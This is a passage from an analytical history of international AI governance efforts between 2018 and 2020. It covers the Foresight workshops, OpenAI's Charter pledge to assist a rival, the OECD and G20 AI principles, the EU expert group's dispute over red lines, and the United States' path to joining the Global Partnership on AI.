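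GoodAI ran the challenge in 2018 as "Solving the AI Race". The organisers planned to accept anything from an essay to a detailed roadmap, with a two-page summary, and to have a panel judge how far each entry improved the chances of a good future for humanity. In the 2018 Foresight report, Duettmann and colleagues judged that the challenge had not provided a complete solution but had helped people to understand parts of the problem, such as the race in AI weapons. A harsher verdict was unlikely, because two of the report's authors were the challenge's director, Olga Afanasjeva, and one of its judges, Roman Yampolskiy. No entry could overcome one limit of the format, which was that the people proposing an agreement were not the ones who would have to keep it.

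### The 2018 Foresight meeting

Foresight's 2018 workshop was about cooperation on AGI between great powers, especially the United States and China. In a survey for the workshop, 72 percent of respondents had voted for coordination as the theme.

The report lists 51 participants, a few of whom joined remotely. Six came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and two each from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group. Many of the rest worked for safety charities, universities or technology firms. It was a Track 2, or unofficial, meeting about two great powers, and no government body of any country is on the list. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, the Chinese companies that the report names as active in AI, are also absent, as is every other institution in mainland China. The nearest institution listed is the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

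The authors admitted that their "generally Western backgrounds" might limit what they saw. They said that defining good AI as AI that complies with human rights may seem neutral to a Western reader but not to a Chinese official, and suggested looking for definitions that did not rely on individual rights. They also thought that "safety" might sound in China like an obstacle to efficiency. These guesses may have been sensible, but the Chinese government and Chinese companies were not there to correct them.

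The authors expected Congress, the White House and the courts to largely ignore AGI in the near future, which would leave American policy to existing military doctrine and the priorities of individual leaders. They thought the Chinese government could test new technology sooner, and guessed that it would have zones for fully driverless cars about five years before the United States. They proposed such zones as a subject for early talks. Both countries would have to decide who pays when a driverless car hits someone, and they could share what they learned without putting either at a military disadvantage.

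The authors reported general scepticism that anyone could persuade states to use less AI in their armed forces, since each state expects others to use it. They considered talks between the two militaries unrealistic and recommended small private gatherings with particular officials instead, because large media events tend to turn adversarial. They also looked to films to change attitudes, but did not claim that any of this would be enough.

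They also argued that a race to AGI might be harder to manage than the nuclear arms race. Few leaders find a nuclear attack attractive in itself, whereas whoever builds AGI could expect large profits. If one country seemed close to AGI, its adversaries would have a strong incentive to stop it, possibly whatever the consequences. The leading country might insist that its system was safe and would benefit everybody, but it would struggle to prove this.

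The session on companies raised a problem with the standard advice to share information. If one developer is far ahead and knows it, sharing that knowledge can reduce the danger, because the leader has time to be careful. If developers are evenly matched, detailed knowledge of one another's progress may lead each to skimp a little more on safety. The authors still expected that in practice teams that share more would trust each other more, and they hoped developers would agree on mechanisms early. They cited joint research by OpenAI and DeepMind on teaching systems through human feedback as a good sign.

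Two further sessions covered computer security and blockchains, which are shared records that are hard to alter. On computer security, the authors argued that no attempt at coordination could succeed if the parties ignored their vulnerability to cyberattack.

The main recommendations included starting with concrete issues where little was at stake, to set precedents for harder ones, and building a lasting community of experts and decision-makers who trusted one another and could coordinate quickly if necessary.

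The remaining recommendation was to make it easier to achieve measurable progress in safety research. A researcher who makes a system more capable can often point to a better score. One who tries to align a system with human values has no comparable score, and so finds it harder to publish and to compete for jobs and grants. The report recommended that senior researchers break the problem into pieces that junior ones could solve. It also suggested presenting safety as a matter of security, because nobody wants to deploy an insecure system. This was probably the most practical advice in the report, because it did not need any government's consent and because rival developers would have had trouble writing a safety standard without some way to measure safety.

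The report also describes a far more ambitious proposal, the "Benevolent AGI Treaty" that Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy called for in *Beyond MAD?*. Under the treaty, leading industrial nations would work together on AGI and its safety through the United Nations. A new agency, such as a global task force, might monitor AGI research worldwide and enforce safety guidelines. If it had come into force, the treaty would have reached step 5 of the scale. There is no record that any government pursued it.

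Duettmann and colleagues compared the proposal with a global council on AI safety, an idea from their 2017 meeting. They repeated their warning from that meeting that such a body would pass resolutions with no effect unless it had an efficient way to make decisions and there were good reasons to obey them.

The 2017 group had considered some ways to enforce an agreement. One was to sort AI systems into green, yellow and red levels and ban the red ones, which would include systems that improve themselves. Another was to write the agreement into software that would automatically publish a state's secrets if the state broke the rules. It seems unlikely that a defence ministry would agree to install such software. The group recognised that a bug or a hacker could trigger the penalty, and recalled the doomsday machines that strategists discussed in the Cold War.

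### The 2019 follow-up

Foresight held its next meeting in San Francisco on 20 June 2019, under the Chatham House Rule. The list of just over 50 participants again included staff from DeepMind and Google Brain but no one from a government body. The only person listed under OpenAI, Tasha McCauley, was a member of its board. One participant came from Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The subject was now "concrete strategies" for cooperation. Brian Tse, an Oxford researcher who led the session on China, reported that Chinese and international actors still had no mechanism for coordinating to reduce AI risks. He proposed an initiative to create one. It would address accidents, misuse, racing and the sharing of benefits, and would work through laboratories and expert communities, which might keep talking while their governments quarrelled. The timing was poor because the United States was tightening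 its checks on Chinese investment and academic exchanges, and some feared that even well-meant technical exchange could lead to uses that damaged national security.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute reported on the progress of more than two dozen project ideas from a conference in Puerto Rico earlier that year. Three were well developed: support for an international agreement on autonomous weapons, a platform for forecasting technological progress, and a legal instrument with which AGI companies could commit to sharing profits above some very high level. Others had begun but lacked staff and money, including a research centre modelled on CERN that would develop AI for health. At least a dozen lacked a clear leader or a host institution.

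Aguirre thought the field mainly lacked capable people to lead projects. He believed it had enough ideas and willing people, and his institute had a list of over 1,000 prospective volunteers. He also considered money less scarce than in much of the charity sector. Rivalry between great powers can't explain the shortage of leaders, because many of the stalled projects did not depend on the US or Chinese government.

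Most of the next steps in the report were voluntary and open to anyone, such as building partnerships or exploring scenarios. Few named a responsible party, and none had a deadline. The Partnership on AI had one of the clearer tasks. It was already consulting researchers about when to publish risky work, and it would "possibly look into" a service to help them foresee harmful uses. Some participants also wanted papers to include a section on unintended consequences. If a journal had adopted this, it would have been a small but concrete rule, since any reader can check whether a paper has such a section.

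### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter of April 2018 comes closest among these texts to naming a duty. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI said it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

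OpenAI's Charter promised that the laboratory would stop competing with a rival and start helping it if the rival, provided it shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously, came close to building artificial general intelligence first. This was a remarkable promise, because keeping it would mean giving up the chance to be first. The conditions would be hard to apply. The Charter's typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but a rival might put its chance at 60 percent while OpenAI put it at 40. The Charter names no one to settle the difference, and OpenAI could hardly make a good estimate unless the rival showed it unreleased work. Somebody would also have to judge the rival's values and its attention to safety, and the rival would have to want the help.

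OpenAI wrote in the same document that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough. It therefore planned to compete hard until a suitable rival was perhaps two years from success, and then to stop, just when it had the most to lose by stopping. This plan is fully open to the doubt about whether norms agreed when little is at stake will hold when much is.

OpenAI's promise belongs between steps 2 and 3 of the scale. It names a party and an action, but an outsider could not tell when the company was due to act. It also committed only OpenAI. Duettmann and colleagues still welcomed it in 2018, because people can hold a company to account for a public statement, and they hoped other organisations would make similar promises.

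OpenAI soon faced a test of a milder part of the Charter, its statement that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. In early 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a system that generates text, because people might use it for spam or fake news. Some praised the decision, while others disliked the move towards closed research. Participants at Foresight's 2019 meeting noted a more general risk that companies might cite social responsibility as a pretext for protecting their intellectual property. OpenAI's decision was consistent with the Charter, but withholding a model was a much easier test than helping a competitor.

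The harder promise has not been clearly tested. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a public appeal about OpenAI's duties as a non-profit, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI". He also expected that somebody would probably build it during the current presidential term. If OpenAI was that close, a rival might have been too. Yet there is no public record of OpenAI declaring that a rival had met the promise's conditions, or explaining why none had, so it is unclear whether the company broke the promise or would have kept it.

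OpenAI kept the Charter, including the commitment to stop and assist, when it reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over its change of corporate structure, according to 80,000 Hours' interview *OpenAI*. In April 2026 the company published a new statement, Altman's *Our principles* (2026). Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals heres whats changing* (2026) compared the two documents and found no mention of stepping aside for another project in the new one. OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website that August.

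## The case for broad voluntary principles first

Many advisers to the governments that took up AI in 2018 and 2019 wanted to begin with voluntary principles. Most of these governments were thinking about software that companies already sold, not the race to AGI that OpenAI had in mind when it wrote its Charter. The advisers reasoned that a treaty would take years, and the technology would have changed by then. They thought countries that disagreed about rules might still agree on general aims and tighten them later. They also expected companies, which had much of the expertise, to join more willingly if the principles weren't binding.

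### Why soft law looked better than a treaty

Wallach and Marchant made this argument most fully in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (2018), writing that AI was accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts were slowing down. In *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics* (2019), they predicted that regulators would not have suitable rules ready by the time new applications began to affect society.

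The OECD later faced a small version of this problem. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defined an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". After chatbots and image generators became common, the organisation wanted to make clear that systems producing text or pictures also counted. According to the OECD, its digital policy committee approved a new definition on 16 October 2023, and its governing council adopted it on 8 November. To change a definition in a treaty, the parties would normally have had to negotiate an amendment and then each ratify it.

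Soft law also spreads between countries more easily. Wallach and Marchant pointed out that countries commonly adopt technical standards and testing procedures from international bodies such as the IEEE instead of writing their own. Many countries cannot write their own, but a poor country with no AI regulator could take over a list of best practices at little cost and adapt it to local needs.

Daly and colleagues gave a more psychological reason for a light touch. In their view, people who feel constrained by outsiders tend to respond with the behaviour they are supposed to give up, so ethicists should avoid dictating what is right and work closely with engineers and companies. They admitted that ethics done this way has to be narrow and pragmatic, but thought that more radical demands made from a distance typically have hardly any practical effect.

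None of these writers wanted to do without law entirely. Wallach wrote that some laws were certainly necessary to deter dangerous practices, protect rights and deal with egregious violations. He and Marchant also accepted that countries could settle the question of autonomous weapons only internationally. Other researchers wanted much more central authority. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) lists proposals for specialised intergovernmental agencies, and Erdelyi and Goldsmith's 2018 proposal for an "International Artificial Intelligence Organisation".

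The claim that general aims can later become binding rules is the hardest part of the argument to assess. Chesterman cites human rights as a precedent. But the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the two main treaties based on it entered into force only in 1976. Those 28 years offer little reassurance to anyone who prefers soft law because AI moves too fast for treaties.

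### Enforcement without a treaty

Wallach and Marchant conceded that soft law's obvious weakness is that it is difficult, or even impossible, to enforce directly. They answered that others could often punish violators indirectly.

Their best example was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which can act against deceptive business practices. The FTC considers it deceptive for a company to promise publicly that it will follow a code and then break it. AI companies could therefore write a code of best practice that each was free to sign or not, and the FTC could pursue any signatory that broke it.

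Courts could also help. If someone sues a manufacturer over an injury and no regulation applies, the judge may look to a private standard to decide how careful the manufacturer should have been. The manufacturer has a partial defence if it followed the standard, and ignoring it weakens its case. Large buyers can refuse suppliers that lack a certificate, as many do with the ISO 9000 quality management standards. Liability insurers, cautious after their asbestos losses, were increasingly requiring companies that handle nanomaterials to run risk management programmes, often with a promise to follow a voluntary code. Wallach and Marchant thought journals and funding agencies could impose similar conditions on researchers.

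These are serious proposals, and the FTC, buyers and insurers were already using such methods in other fields. But the methods work only if the code is concrete. Suppose a company promises that an outside laboratory will test each of its medical programs before sale. The FTC can find out whether the laboratory did so. If the company promised only that its programs would be "safe", the FTC would first have to show what that meant, and the company could dispute it. A judge or an insurer would have the same difficulty.

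Indirect enforcement is also in tension with the hope that companies will join a code because it does not bind them. If signing exposes a company to FTC enforcement, the company is safest signing a vague code. Pressure from buyers and insurers might overcome this, because a company that needs a contract or an insurance policy has to meet the standard.

Wallach and Marchant wanted concrete texts. They suggested that the congress they were planning should start with algorithms whose workings nobody can fully explain, and set out which tests such systems must pass before a risky use and where nobody should use them at all. Meanwhile, governments took up a much more general text.

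### How the OECD wrote its principles

The OECD had studied AI since 2016, when it held a forum on the subject. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy agreed to set up an expert group to work out the scope of a set of principles. The group met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and for the last time in Dubai in February, in the same week as the second roundtable.

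The OECD lists 55 members of the group, 33 of whom represented a country or the European Commission. The chairman, Wonki Min, was South Korea's vice-minister for science and also chaired the committee that would receive the group's work. The United States had three members, from the State Department, the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation. The business delegation included people from IBM and Microsoft, and trade unions and privacy campaigners also had seats. Verity Harding of DeepMind and Jack Clark of OpenAI were invited experts, so two laboratories trying to build AGI had a say in the text. New Zealand's member was Olivia Erdelyi, who had proposed an international AI organisation. Russia, which did not belong to the OECD, had two members, but the list includes nobody from China.

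According to the OECD, the committee of officials then turned the expert group's final document into a draft recommendation, consulted other parts of the organisation and approved the text at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. Ministers adopted it in Paris on 22 May. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the signatories as the OECD's 36 members, including the United States, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

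The advocates of soft law were right that it would be faster. The whole process took a year from the decision to form the group, while the Council of Europe's convention took five years just to reach signature.

The OECD can adopt either voluntary Recommendations or Decisions, which legally bind every member that does not abstain. The committee was already aiming for a Recommendation when it set up the expert group. Nobody asked the experts for a binding text, so their deliberations can't show whether one was possible.

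The Recommendation has two sections. The first contains five principles for everyone involved with AI, on inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. The second contains five recommendations to governments: to fund research, support the sharing of data and knowledge, review their regulations, prepare workers for change and cooperate with one another.

### What the safety principle requires

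According to the OECD's safety principle, AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". The people who build and run them should manage risks systematically at every stage, and keep track of data, processes and decisions so that others can later analyse what a system did.

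Under the principle, a company that sells a program for finding tumours on hospital scans should plan for a tired doctor who trusts the program too much, because this is a foreseeable misuse. The company should also keep records of the scans it used to train the program, so that someone can later work out why the program missed a tumour. This goes further than Japan's 2017 draft, and the record-keeping is fairly close to something an outsider could check.

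But the company doesn't have to test its program on any particular kind of patient or reach any particular level of accuracy. If a test goes badly, it may still sell the program, because nobody is responsible for deciding which risks are unreasonable. The duties to keep records and manage risks are also qualified. Developers should manage risks "based on their roles, the context, and their ability to act". This is sensible, because a hospital and a software company can't do the same things, but it also lets almost any company justify having done less.

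The OECD principles contain little on the main concerns of the safety researchers who had met at Asilomar and Tokyo. They contain nothing on racing between developers. The closest they come to a rule about control is in the principle on values, which gives "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard. The OECD also defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", whereas the researchers feared, among other things, systems that pursue objectives nobody intended.

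The OECD's stated purpose was to promote both innovation and trust, and it wanted a text that would preserve "economic incentives to innovate". A ban or a compulsory delay before release would not have fitted that purpose, so it would be unfair to call the text a failed safety agreement.

### The G20 takes up the text

G20 ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its Recommendation. China and Russia had not signed the Recommendation, but all G20 members attended the meeting. In a joint statement, the ministers said the "G20 AI Principles" would guide them, and described these principles as "non-binding" and drawn from the OECD's Recommendation (G20, 2019). The G20's leaders welcomed the principles at their summit in Osaka later that month.

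G20 ministers weakened the text. In the annex that contains the principles, the G20 "supports" the first section, which is largely about what developers and users of AI should do, but only "takes note of" the second, which is about what governments should do. In diplomatic language, taking note of a text means only acknowledging that it exists.

A year later, under Saudi Arabia's presidency, the G20 ministers went a little further. Eye of Riyadh's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers agree to realize digital technologies* reproduces a statement in which ministers supported both sections of the principles and each committed to advancing them. They also attached a list of national policies as examples. This is some evidence that wide agreement can lead to firmer commitments, but it is weak because each government committed itself only "in accordance with national priorities", which lets a government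 justify neglecting safety by citing other priorities.

### The Partnership on AI and AI for Good

The Partnership on AI applied the same approach to companies. Its founders, who included Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon, wanted to explain AI to the public and develop good practice together. Meyer (2017) reported in *Google, Facebook's AI group adds new members* that the group had announced 22 new members in May 2017. They included Intel, Sony and Salesforce, as well as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. Both companies and some of their critics were therefore willing to join a group that did not bind them. The group's eight tenets were general aims, but it was much more specific about other people's products. In 2019 it published ten requirements that American courts should consider before using software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.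 It placed no comparable requirements on its own members' most advanced systems during this period.

The AI for Good summits, which the ITU held in Geneva from 2017, focused mainly on using AI in medicine, farming and disaster relief. UN agencies could meet companies and researchers there, and by 2018 the organisers were concentrating on practical projects. One useful result was a group that the ITU and the World Health Organization set up in 2018 to work out how to test medical AI. A shared test is much closer to a usable safety rule than another list of aims, though it covered only one field and developers could ignore it. The summits produced no agreement among governments, and the ITU did not present them as negotiations.

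### The dispute over red lines in the European Union

The European Commission appointed its own group of 52 experts in 2018 and asked them for guidelines on trustworthy AI. One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. His candidates included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens.

The group published its guidelines in April 2019 without any red lines, and listed the uses these would have ruled out as "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that month that other members had wanted the phrase "red lines" removed, and that industry had far too much influence on a group that included only a few ethicists. He accused companies of "ethics washing", or holding ethical debates in order to delay laws. Yet he also thought the guidelines were the best available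 anywhere.

The reply to Metzinger is that voluntary guidelines cannot ban anything, so they were the wrong place for red lines. The same group called for a ban on mass scoring of people in its policy recommendations of June 2019. The European Union's AI Act, a binding law of 2024, prohibits certain kinds of social scoring. It does not apply to military systems, so it still does not include Metzinger's other red line, on weapons.

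Metzinger was right that the group weakened the text, and his account of how it did so is credible, although he was a party to the dispute. His larger charge was that voluntary guidelines serve to delay binding law. The law came five years later and included one of the bans he wanted. The guidelines may have delayed it, or they may have helped lawmakers see what needed banning, and the sequence of events is consistent with either explanation.

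### What the surveys of guidelines found

Many lists of principles had been published by 2019, when Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 documents. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of them, but no principle appeared in all 84. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) lists the survey's five core principles as transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The survey also found that writers differed substantially over what these principles meant, how important they were, where they applied and how to put them into practice.

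Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues published a larger survey of 200 documents in 2023. They confirmed most of these findings, according to Natorski, and added reliability and safety to the list of priorities. Companies and government institutions had written most of the documents, and international organisations had written fewer.

Counts of this kind make agreement look deeper than it is. One guideline may require a company to let inspectors examine its software, while another may require only that it tell customers they are talking to a machine, yet both count as support for transparency. This disagreement would surface early in any attempt to turn the two guidelines into a treaty.

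The surveys still support part of the case for soft law. Engineers, officials and campaigners in many countries listed similar worries, so negotiators of a later treaty would not have had to start by arguing over which subjects to discuss. The surveys are much weaker evidence that this overlap was already an agreement. Natorski cites a UN advisory body that counted "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" by 2024 but found no comprehensive global framework for putting AI policy into effect.

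### What the OECD text changed

The usual objection to voluntary principles is that they change little by themselves and can give governments an excuse for not passing laws. The OECD principles are the fairest test of this objection because they had unusually wide backing and the OECD followed up on them.

The OECD's clearest influence on law is its updated definition of an AI system, which the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both adopted (OECD, 2024). A law's definitions determine which products it covers. Under this one, an AI system "infers" from its input how to produce an output, which helps lawyers separate a program that has learned to rank job applicants from one that adds up their exam marks. Shared wording also means that a company selling in several countries doesn't have to ask in each one whether its product counts as AI.

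Both laws, however, use the 2023 wording of the definition, which the OECD had revised partly to fit with other international processes, so the influence may have gone both ways. The definition also imposed no duties. Lawmakers who wanted to require testing still had to decide who must test what, which the OECD's safety principle did not specify.

The report's evidence on national policy is broader but weaker. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017. By January 2024, 41 of the governments that had adopted the Recommendation had one, and South Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that theirs drew on the Recommendation's principles. The United Kingdom and Israel had principles of their own that reflected the OECD's, and the American standards agency's guidance on risk used an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems. The OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives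 from 70 jurisdictions.

We cannot tell from the number of initiatives how many the principles caused. Governments report their own policies, and many would have written an AI strategy anyway once their neighbours had one. The report's examples of governments applying the transparency principle include a French law on algorithms in government passed in 2016, three years before the principle existed. The OECD itself described what governments had issued on human rights and bias as primarily non-binding.

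Some of the examples show what a concrete rule looks like. Canada requires federal institutions to complete and publish an assessment before they launch an automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions, and anyone can check whether they have published it. But Canada's directive took effect in April 2019, the month before the OECD adopted its principles, so it can't be an example of those principles leading to a binding rule. It also covers only Canada's own government.

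The OECD revised the Recommendation again in May 2024. Ministers added that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD's report connected the change to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at a summit that the United Kingdom held in November 2023. Safety researchers had raised this worry for years before ministers addressed it in the text, five years after its adoption.

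The new clause helps the case for soft law in one respect, because the OECD could add it at an ordinary meeting of ministers without reopening a treaty. It made the text broader but is no more binding than the old clauses. Governments must accept the Recommendation to join the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that now works within the OECD. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, they must also pay annual dues of 20,000 euros and show that they are active in promoting responsible AI. These conditions apply only to governments that want to be members, and they don't require developers to test anything.

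Later defenders of soft law are more careful about what it can do. The Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* still favours it where binding law is lacking, but concedes that international arrangements are inconsistent and fragmented, noting that no comprehensive international register of AI incidents exists. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that wants many separate bodies to coordinate AI policy, accepts that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses. A register would be a good next task for soft law, because companies could agree to report accidents without first agreeing on what makes a system safe. Governments would then know more about which binding rules are worth years of negotiation.

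## What the United States and China wanted

An accident register or any other firmer rule would have needed the cooperation of the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies were. Both governments accepted the G20 principles in June 2019, but they wanted different things from international talks. American officials thought early rules would slow down useful technology and add bureaucracy. The Chinese government planned to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wanted a say in rules that other countries had been writing without it.

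### The White House summit of May 2018

On 10 May 2018 the White House brought together more than 100 officials, researchers and business leaders to discuss AI. O'Brien (2018) reported in *Tech leaders push for more White House focus on AI* that Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft attended, along with banks, drugmakers, carmakers and food companies. Journalists could not attend, but the White House published the speech by the host, Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Donald Trump.

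Kratsios set out the American position in his speech, included in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018). He argued that most of AI's benefits and problems were still unknown, and that this was "no excuse for preemptive government intervention". He said barriers to innovation would only make the future "move overseas", and gave the example of drones, which were delivering medicines in Rwanda while American regulations kept them grounded in Raleigh, North Carolina. He applied the same reasoning to diplomacy, saying that his government was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts" and that the United States would not limit itself with "international commitments rooted in fear of worst-case scenarios".

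Kratsios also pointed out that nobody had regulated flight before the Wright brothers flew. Safety researchers had used the same example to argue for preparing early, because the Wrights flew decades sooner than one of the brothers had predicted. Kratsios's example is a good argument against making inventors ask permission, but it is little help in deciding what to do once a technology is in use. When Congress began to regulate civil aviation in 1926, it could learn from many earlier crashes. The safety researchers doubted that there would be the same chance to learn with very advanced AI systems.

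Although Kratsios objected to some international texts, his office took credit for negotiating a G7 statement on AI that March, which dealt with economic growth, trust and inclusion. The previous administration had also warned against rushing to regulate, but it had called for assurances that AI systems would operate "safely and securely", according to the South China Morning Post's *White House assures Google, Facebook AI won’t get heavy hand*. The discussion sessions at the 2018 summit covered research, jobs, regulatory barriers and uses in particular industries, but none was about safety.

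Much of the criticism of Kratsios at the time came from people who wanted the government to compete harder. An economist from the Obama White House told O'Brien that the administration's silence on AI was "a huge missed opportunity". An Intel executive warned that other countries were getting organised, and universities wanted more money for basic research. Kratsios responded by announcing a committee of senior officials to coordinate federal spending on AI. The people invited to the White House did not press him to negotiate with anyone abroad.

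### A climate panel for AI

France and Canada were working on a different idea, an international panel on AI. President Emmanuel Macron had proposed it in March 2018, when he presented France's AI strategy. In June he and Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, called for an international study group to share research and good practice, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). That December, at a G7 conference in Montréal, the two governments announced plans for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Their model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research so that governments can negotiate from the same facts.

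The mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada gave the panel no power to make rules, though its analysis was meant "to guide AI policy development". The panel would write reports when its members asked for them, set up working groups and look for gaps between existing efforts. The suggested themes included privacy, justice and the future of work, but not weapons or AGI.

Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of The Future Society, which had helped run the first Dubai roundtable, supported the plan. He argued that countries tolerate different levels of risk, citing a survey in which people in Nigeria, Turkey and South Africa were about twice as willing as people in Britain, Germany and Belgium to let a robot perform major surgery on them. A race between states and companies could then push all of them to relax their precautions. In *AI & Global Governance*, Miailhe (2018) hoped a panel would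 give governments solid facts and, in time, prepare the way for effective governance wherever they had common ground. He acknowledged that critics found the IPCC imprecise about uncertainty, and that a panel on AI would have to separate serious reports from scaremongering.

In *French Proposal for an “IPCC of AI”*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Chivot argued against the proposal. She wrote that climate scientists have an objective truth to find, whereas no panel can work out how much economic disruption a country should accept in return for technological progress. She also thought that enough international groups already worked on AI ethics, and that G7 countries would achieve more by linking their research laboratories.

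Chivot was right that scientists cannot settle such trade-offs, but many disputes about AI are factual. The panel could have compared the evidence on how often face recognition programs misidentify people with dark skin, or how reliably driverless cars stop for children. Getting access to evidence was a bigger difficulty. Climate researchers can mostly study public data, while much of the best evidence about a commercial AI system belongs to the company that sells it. The panel's mandate would not have required companies to share it.

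The panel would also have been harder for China to join than the IPCC, its model. The Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a draft from May of that year, asked participants to commit to ten shared values, one of which was to promote and protect democratic values, including the free market and the freedom of the press. The IPCC, to which China belongs, asks for no such commitment. France and Canada wanted the panel to become a "global point of reference", but the terms they drafted would probably have kept out China, one of the two leading AI powers. The other, the United States, then refused to join for its own reasons.

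### How the United States refused and then joined

Canada and France released the draft in Paris on 16 May 2019. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union as having expressed interest. The United States was the only G7 country that was neither a founder nor on the list. The panel was to launch at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August, with a steering committee, a secretariat and an annual meeting of experts.

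The launch did not happen. The G7 leaders only "acknowledge" an initiative by France and Canada, "as well as other related initiatives", in their *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019). By then the initiative was called the Global Partnership on AI. Its name no longer resembled that of the climate panel, which may have helped with an American government that had decided to leave the Paris climate agreement, though neither founder is known to have given this as the reason for the change. In October Macron announced that centres in Paris and Montréal would support the partnership and that the OECD would host its secretariat, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

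By January 2020 officials from the other six countries were meeting every two weeks to prepare the launch. France's digital minister, Cédric O, said there was "a common consensus but for one country". Biometric Update's *U.S. pushes back against international AI regulation efforts* reports the American objections, drawing on interviews in WIRED. The White House considered the body unnecessary bureaucracy. Lynne Parker, Kratsios's deputy, feared that it could be "too heavy-handed" and would duplicate the OECD's work. She also said it was unethical to hold AI back so much that people did not want to use it.

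Parker's ethical argument is a serious one, because delaying a program that finds cancers doctors miss by a year would lead to deaths. But the partnership's guidance would not have been legally binding, so it could have delayed a product only if a government or company chose to act on it. Her concern makes more sense as a worry that the advice would lead to regulation, since the European Commission was about to publish its own plans for regulating AI and Kratsios was urging it to use a set of American regulatory principles instead. The complaint about duplication was weaker, because the OECD had already agreed to host the secretariat and could have prevented much of the overlap.

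The United States gave way on 28 May 2020, when G7 technology ministers agreed to launch the partnership. Kratsios cited China as the reason, telling the Associated Press in *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties. In a newspaper article the day before, excerpted in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), he wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to punish critics of its response to the pandemic. He also objected to China's health codes, which used colours to determine who could go out and who had to quarantine.

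China cannot be the whole explanation. The White House cited the authoritarian threat as a reason to join, but in January, four months earlier, its science office had used the same threat to argue the other way. It said the best way to counter authoritarian uses of AI was for America and its partners to remain centres of innovation and avoid "heavy handed innovation-killing models".

The terms had also become clearer. Kratsios said that his side had "worked very hard" to ensure that the partnership would not set standards or make policy. The Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) records that the United States held the G7 presidency that year and that he and a colleague led the ministers' meeting. It would have been awkward for them to chair it as the only objectors. No single cause seems enough to explain the decision, but the American government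 probably joined because China gave it a reason to and the agreed limits meant that joining would commit it to little.

 

The panel France and Canada first announced was always going to be advisory, so the limits took little away from their plan and mainly restricted what the panel could later become. Fifteen founding members issued a joint statement in June. ActuIA, a French news site on AI, lists India, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea among them, as well as the G7 and the European Union, but not China. The members promised to support AI consistent with human rights and "our shared democratic values". The working groups on the future of work and the commercial use of AI were run from Paris and the others from Montréal, according to FCC Singapore.

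### Why Washington accepted the OECD principles

The United States accepted the OECD's principles in May 2019, though it was missing from the panel's list of interested countries that month. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence for the American People* says the principles reflected many American priorities, such as removing barriers to innovation, funding long-term research and training workers. These were also aims of the American AI Initiative, which Trump had started by executive order that February. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles*, Alexander (2019) of the Commerce Department called the agreement the first significant step in a global approach to trustworthy AI.

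An OECD official gave the National Observer (2019) a less flattering explanation, that the Americans wanted to keep some control over international agreements on technology and worried that Europeans had been setting the world's rules since the EU's data protection regulation. Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD's work on the digital economy, said that the United States had made compromises throughout the negotiations. The two explanations are compatible, because by taking part the Americans both limited European influence over the text and got one that matched their own policy.

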